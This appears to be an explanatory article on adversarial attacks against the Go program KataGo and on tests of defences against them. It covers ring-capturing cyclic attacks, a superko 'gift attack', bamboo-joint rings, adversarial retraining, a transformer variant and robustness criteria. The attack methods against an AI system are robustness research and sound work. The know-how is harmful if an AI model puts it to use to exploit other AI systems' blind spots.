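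## Did the defences tested in 2024 make KataGo robust?

The defences did not make KataGo robust. By training on cyclic attacks, KataGo learned to beat the attackers it had trained against, but the team kept finding new attackers that beat it, usually by again capturing a ring of its stones. Some defences increased the compute needed for an attack, mainly when KataGo searches a lot before each move.

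### The first repair

In December 2022, David Wu began training KataGo against the cyclic attack. He picked positions from the adversary's games in which the attack was under way, and spent several hours adding variations, such as the same group with a different number of liberties. KataGo then started about 0.08% of its self-play games from these positions and played them out as usual. The aim was to improve its handling of rings without weakening its normal play.

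Wang and colleagues tested a network released in May 2023, after five months of this training. Their original adversary won none of 50 games against it at 32 visits, and 5.9% of 2,000 games when the network played without search. They then trained the adversary against the repaired networks for another 1,155 V100 GPU days. After this training, it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000 visits, though the second figure comes from only 40 games. It still won by capturing rings. According to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, it now built them at the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

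The team stopped there because of a conference deadline and thought more training would have raised the win rate further. But each gain had taken more computation than it had against the unrepaired KataGo, so they considered it plausible that after much more adversarial training, KataGo would take too much computation to exploit.

### Three tests of robustness

Wang, Pelrine and Gleave supervised a follow-up study, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2025. The researchers tested three defences with the same attack method and gray-box access as before. Any Go program can lose to a better player, so they first had to define what would count as robust.

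The main criterion in "Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?" is that a program should not make game-losing blunders that a human would avoid. Imagine an observer who knows everything about a game and can hand any of the program's decisions to a player of ordinary skill. If that player would consistently and deliberately turn losses into wins, without the benefit of hindsight, the program is not "human-robust". The word "deliberately" rules out lucky escapes, such as when beginners capture stones that are already dead, as they often do, and ruin an attack they haven't noticed.

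Another criterion is the cost of training an attacker. For a program π, the team defines this roughly as

R_p(π) = min C(σ), over all adversaries σ that beat π in at least a fraction 1 − p of games

C(σ) is the computation used to train σ, and σ may use no more computation per move than π does. Nobody can try every way of training an adversary, so each successful attack gives only an upper bound on R_p. A copy of π wins half its games against π, so even without an experiment we know that the computation needed at p = 0.5 is at most what it took to train π. If π were robust, an attacker would need close to that much.

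The last criterion, which the team calls more speculative, is that a program should be able to overcome its weaknesses by searching more. As a baseline, the team measured how quickly each program improves, as its search increases, against a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. A program fails if it has to add more search to beat an adversary than to beat that copy.

### More training on hand-picked positions

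Wu kept adding positions to KataGo's training, including new kinds of rings that players had found online. The share of self-play games that started from these positions grew to a few tenths of a percent. Tseng and colleagues could therefore check the 2023 forecast by attacking later networks that had trained on rings for longer.

| KataGo network | Adversarial training, compared with May 2023 | Extra training for the cyclic attack, in V100 GPU days | Win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate with more search |
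|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 1× | 1,155 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 visits |
| December 2023 | 3.3× | 1,098 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| May 2024 | 4.7× | 293 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 visits |

The later attacks took less computation and won more often, whereas they should have taken more if the extra adversarial training had been making KataGo harder to exploit. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the two later adversaries started from the one that had learned to beat the May 2023 network. The team also improved its training settings between attacks, and it suspects that a slow curriculum made the December attack take so long. Counting all its training from the start, the adversary that beat the May 2024 network used 9% as much computation as KataGo. The original attack used 10%, based on the 2024 study's higher estimate of the computation used to train KataGo. So nearly five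 times as much adversarial training had not visibly raised the share of KataGo's computation needed for an attack, although rings still made up only a tiny part of KataGo's training.

KataGo learned from each attack. In February 2024, Wu added positions from the December attackers' games to KataGo's training. By May, the cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. The next adversary got around this training by building a larger, oblong ring.

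The team also found an attack that does not use a ring. It depends on superko, a rule that forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. In this "gift attack", KataGo adds a stone to one of its own, and the adversary captures the pair. KataGo would normally take one stone back at once, but superko forbids this because it would restore the board to its position before the gift. One of the adversary's dead groups then comes back to life. The gift would not have helped KataGo even without superko.

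The gift attack, trained with 6% of the computation used to train KataGo, won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. Its win rate falls sharply above 1,024 visits because KataGo can detect the problem by searching only a few moves ahead. Wu found that the network's raw predictions in these positions didn't change with the superko rule, even though the rule is one of its inputs. Similar shapes are common in ordinary games and almost always harmless, so his best guess is that the network learned to treat them as safe everywhere. After he added examples to the training data, the gift attack won none of its 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

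Pelrine tried to reproduce these attacks by hand against the December network. He succeeded with the gift attack when KataGo played without search, but failed at 256 and 512 visits. The cyclic attack trained against that network took him more than 20 attempts at 512 visits. With the larger ring, he won on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits. The attack that worked best against KataGo's newest training was therefore also fairly easy for a human expert to copy.

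### Nine rounds of attack and repair

Wu's method depends on people finding and choosing positions. The team's second defence automated this by training KataGo and the adversary in turn. They started with the KataGo network from the original attack and the adversary that had beaten it. In each round, KataGo trained until its results against the current adversary stopped improving, and then the adversary trained against the retrained KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength. After nine rounds, KataGo was somewhat weaker, losing 66% of games to the original network with both at 4,096 visits, but it was still far stronger than any human.

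KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games at 256 visits against each adversary it trained against, and it kept beating the earlier ones. It rarely reached 100%, even though these opponents play Go badly. The last adversary, which KataGo never trained against, won 59% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 42% when it used 65,536, although the adversary had never trained against KataGo at more than 512 visits. Training this adversary took 26% of the computation used to produce the defended program, with the eight earlier adversaries included in both totals.

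That adversary had been through every round. To test the finished program against a new one, the team trained another adversary from an early checkpoint of the 2023 run, saved before the original had learned to use rings. The new adversary still found a ring attack, based on bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones with a one-point gap between them, and it normally keeps the pairs connected. If the opponent plays in the gap, the owner plays next to that stone and stays connected.

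The adversary gets KataGo to build a ring containing several of these joints, surrounds the ring, and threatens to cut one of the joints. KataGo defends the joint, but this fills the ring's last spare liberty, and the adversary captures the whole ring on the next move. In a game on the project's *Iterated adversarial training* page, KataGo forms the first joint at move 24 and has built a large ring by move 102.

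This adversary, trained with 5% of the computation used to train the defended program, won 81% of games when that program used 512 visits per move but only 4% at 4,096. Another, which started from the 2023 adversary, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. The nine rounds had therefore made KataGo much harder for new adversaries to beat when it searched deeply, but not when it searched only a few hundred positions per move.

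### A transformer in place of the convolutional network

The third defence used a vision transformer, a design first used for images, to test Wu's suggestion that convolution caused the vulnerability. A vision transformer doesn't have to pass information across the board from one point to the next. The team's version divides the board into patches of two by two points. In each of its 16 layers, a mechanism called attention lets every patch draw directly on information from every other patch.

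The team kept KataGo's inputs and output heads and replaced the layers in between. They trained the new program by self-play, starting with four layers, then eight, then 16, which took 563 V100 GPU days in total. It needed far more search than KataGo to play equally well. They estimated its rating at 3,863 with 32,768 visits, just below the highest rating a human had ever reached, and at 3,974 with 65,536 visits. It won two of three games against professionals at 65,536 visits, although it ran on 64 parallel threads, which probably weakened it somewhat.

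The original adversary, which had never seen this program, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After another 409 V100 GPU days of training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Counting its earlier training, the adversary had used more than four times as much computation as the transformer. The result shows that transformers can have the same weakness, but not that exploiting them takes little computation.

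The transformer also misjudged a ring of stones in a simpler test. The team set up the ring on an 11-by-11 board in a position that Black was winning. At 512 visits, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When the team swapped one stone to break the ring, that estimate fell to 1.7%. With 2,048 visits, the transformer judged the original position correctly. The weakness appeared early in its training and grew as the program became stronger.

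A whole ring should be easier to take in on a small board, so the mistake at 11 by 11 suggests that giving the transformer a few more layers would not be enough. The team does not rule out that a deeper transformer might do better. Tseng and colleagues also cite a study of ResTNet, a hybrid of a transformer and a convolutional network, which handled a set of ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size but was still vulnerable.

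### How the 2023 claims held up

Wang and colleagues had concluded that KataGo can learn to resist a fixed attack with little compute, but that this does not protect it against new ones. The 2024 tests supported both conclusions. In the nine-round experiment, the attacks took 5,114 V100 GPU days in total, about 18 times the 282 that the repairs took. That ratio favours a defender who can update the program after every attack. It is less useful to a defender who cannot change the program after release, because they have to stop attacks that nobody has found yet.

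The finding that search is not a practical fix needs some qualification, because 4,096 visits are enough to beat the bamboo-joint adversary in most games. Search works much less well against the strongest cyclic attacks. Every defended program needed more extra search to overcome them than to beat a copy of itself. None of the programs met the human standard either. In most of the cyclic attacks, a player of ordinary skill could save the ring by capturing the adversary's stones inside it, which have few liberties and cannot escape.

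The forecast about how much computation attacks would need is harder to judge. KataGo's own training did not support it, but the nine-round defence did make attacks at high search need more computation. A new adversary trained from the original one used slightly more computation in total, 2,434 V100 GPU days, but won only 5% of games against the defended KataGo at 4,096 visits, compared with the original's 97% against the undefended KataGo. The defence brought no such gain at low search. The bamboo-joint adversary was winning more than 60% of its games at 256 visits after 500 V100 GPU days, less computation than the original adversary had needed to do so against the undefended KataGo.

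The new adversaries' training had stalled, but this doesn't prove that they had reached a limit, because the original adversary's training also stalled before it suddenly improved. The defence had made winning attacks harder to find, but they still existed at 65,536 visits, as the last adversary from the nine rounds had already shown.

### Why the team now suspects self-play

In a 2023 LessWrong comment, Tony Wang suggested two possible causes, convolutional networks and AlphaZero-style training. He said that some multi-agent learning researchers consider it textbook knowledge that simple self-play fails to produce unexploitable players. Given the transformer result, convolution alone is an unlikely explanation, and Tseng and colleagues now consider self-play a likely cause. If neither copy of KataGo can attack a ring, misjudging one doesn't lose games, so training does little to correct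 the mistake.

This explains how KataGo could have missed rings at first, but not why it still misjudged them after training on so many. Wu attributes this to the enormous number of different ring fights. Rings vary in size, the kind of eye they have, whether the group inside is alive, and how many liberties each group has. Self-play covers ordinary fights well, but what the network learns from them doesn't seem to carry over to rings. An adversary can win with only one or two of the remaining gaps, so once it finds them it doesn't need to look for others.

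The results fit this account well. The rings changed over the nine rounds in ways that would matter little to a human defender, yet a repair against one variant often failed against the next. KataGo's developers had more success with the Flying Dagger opening, where they fixed an earlier weakness by adding training positions by hand. The researchers' transformer, which was trained without those positions, lost a game to the professional Ryan Li in that opening. Adding examples probably works better for a single opening, even a complicated one, than for a type of group that can appear anywhere on the board in many forms.

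The argument that self-play causes the weakness still relies on ruling out other explanations. The transformer also learned by self-play, so the experiment included no strong program trained another way for comparison, and Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that the problem could lie in deep learning more generally. The nine-round defence suggests that adding one unusual opponent at a time is not enough. A better test would be to train a strong Go program against a varied population of opponents, or with a method designed to approach a Nash equilibrium, and then attack it. The team suggests both approaches, along with more efficient ways to generate attacks, and defences that update the program while someone is trying to exploit it.

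### KataGo since the study

A stronger KataGo network already existed when the May 2024 network came out. KataGo's training log records the first of a series of larger, stronger networks on 2 May 2024, but Tseng and colleagues did not test these because their modified code could not yet run them. Training has continued since, and in April 2026 the project began generating self-play games with a much larger network trained by an outside contributor and the company ZhiziGo.

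KataGo has since moved to transformers as well. Version 1.16.5 included experimental support for training them, and a full release followed in 2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, a Go analysis service that adopted the new networks, advertises stronger analysis and fewer mistakes in complicated fights but gives no results against cyclic attacks. The 2024 experiment is a reason not to assume that the new design has fixed the problem, although these networks are much stronger than the team's transformer and were trained on far more data. Someone would have to train a new adversary against them to find out.
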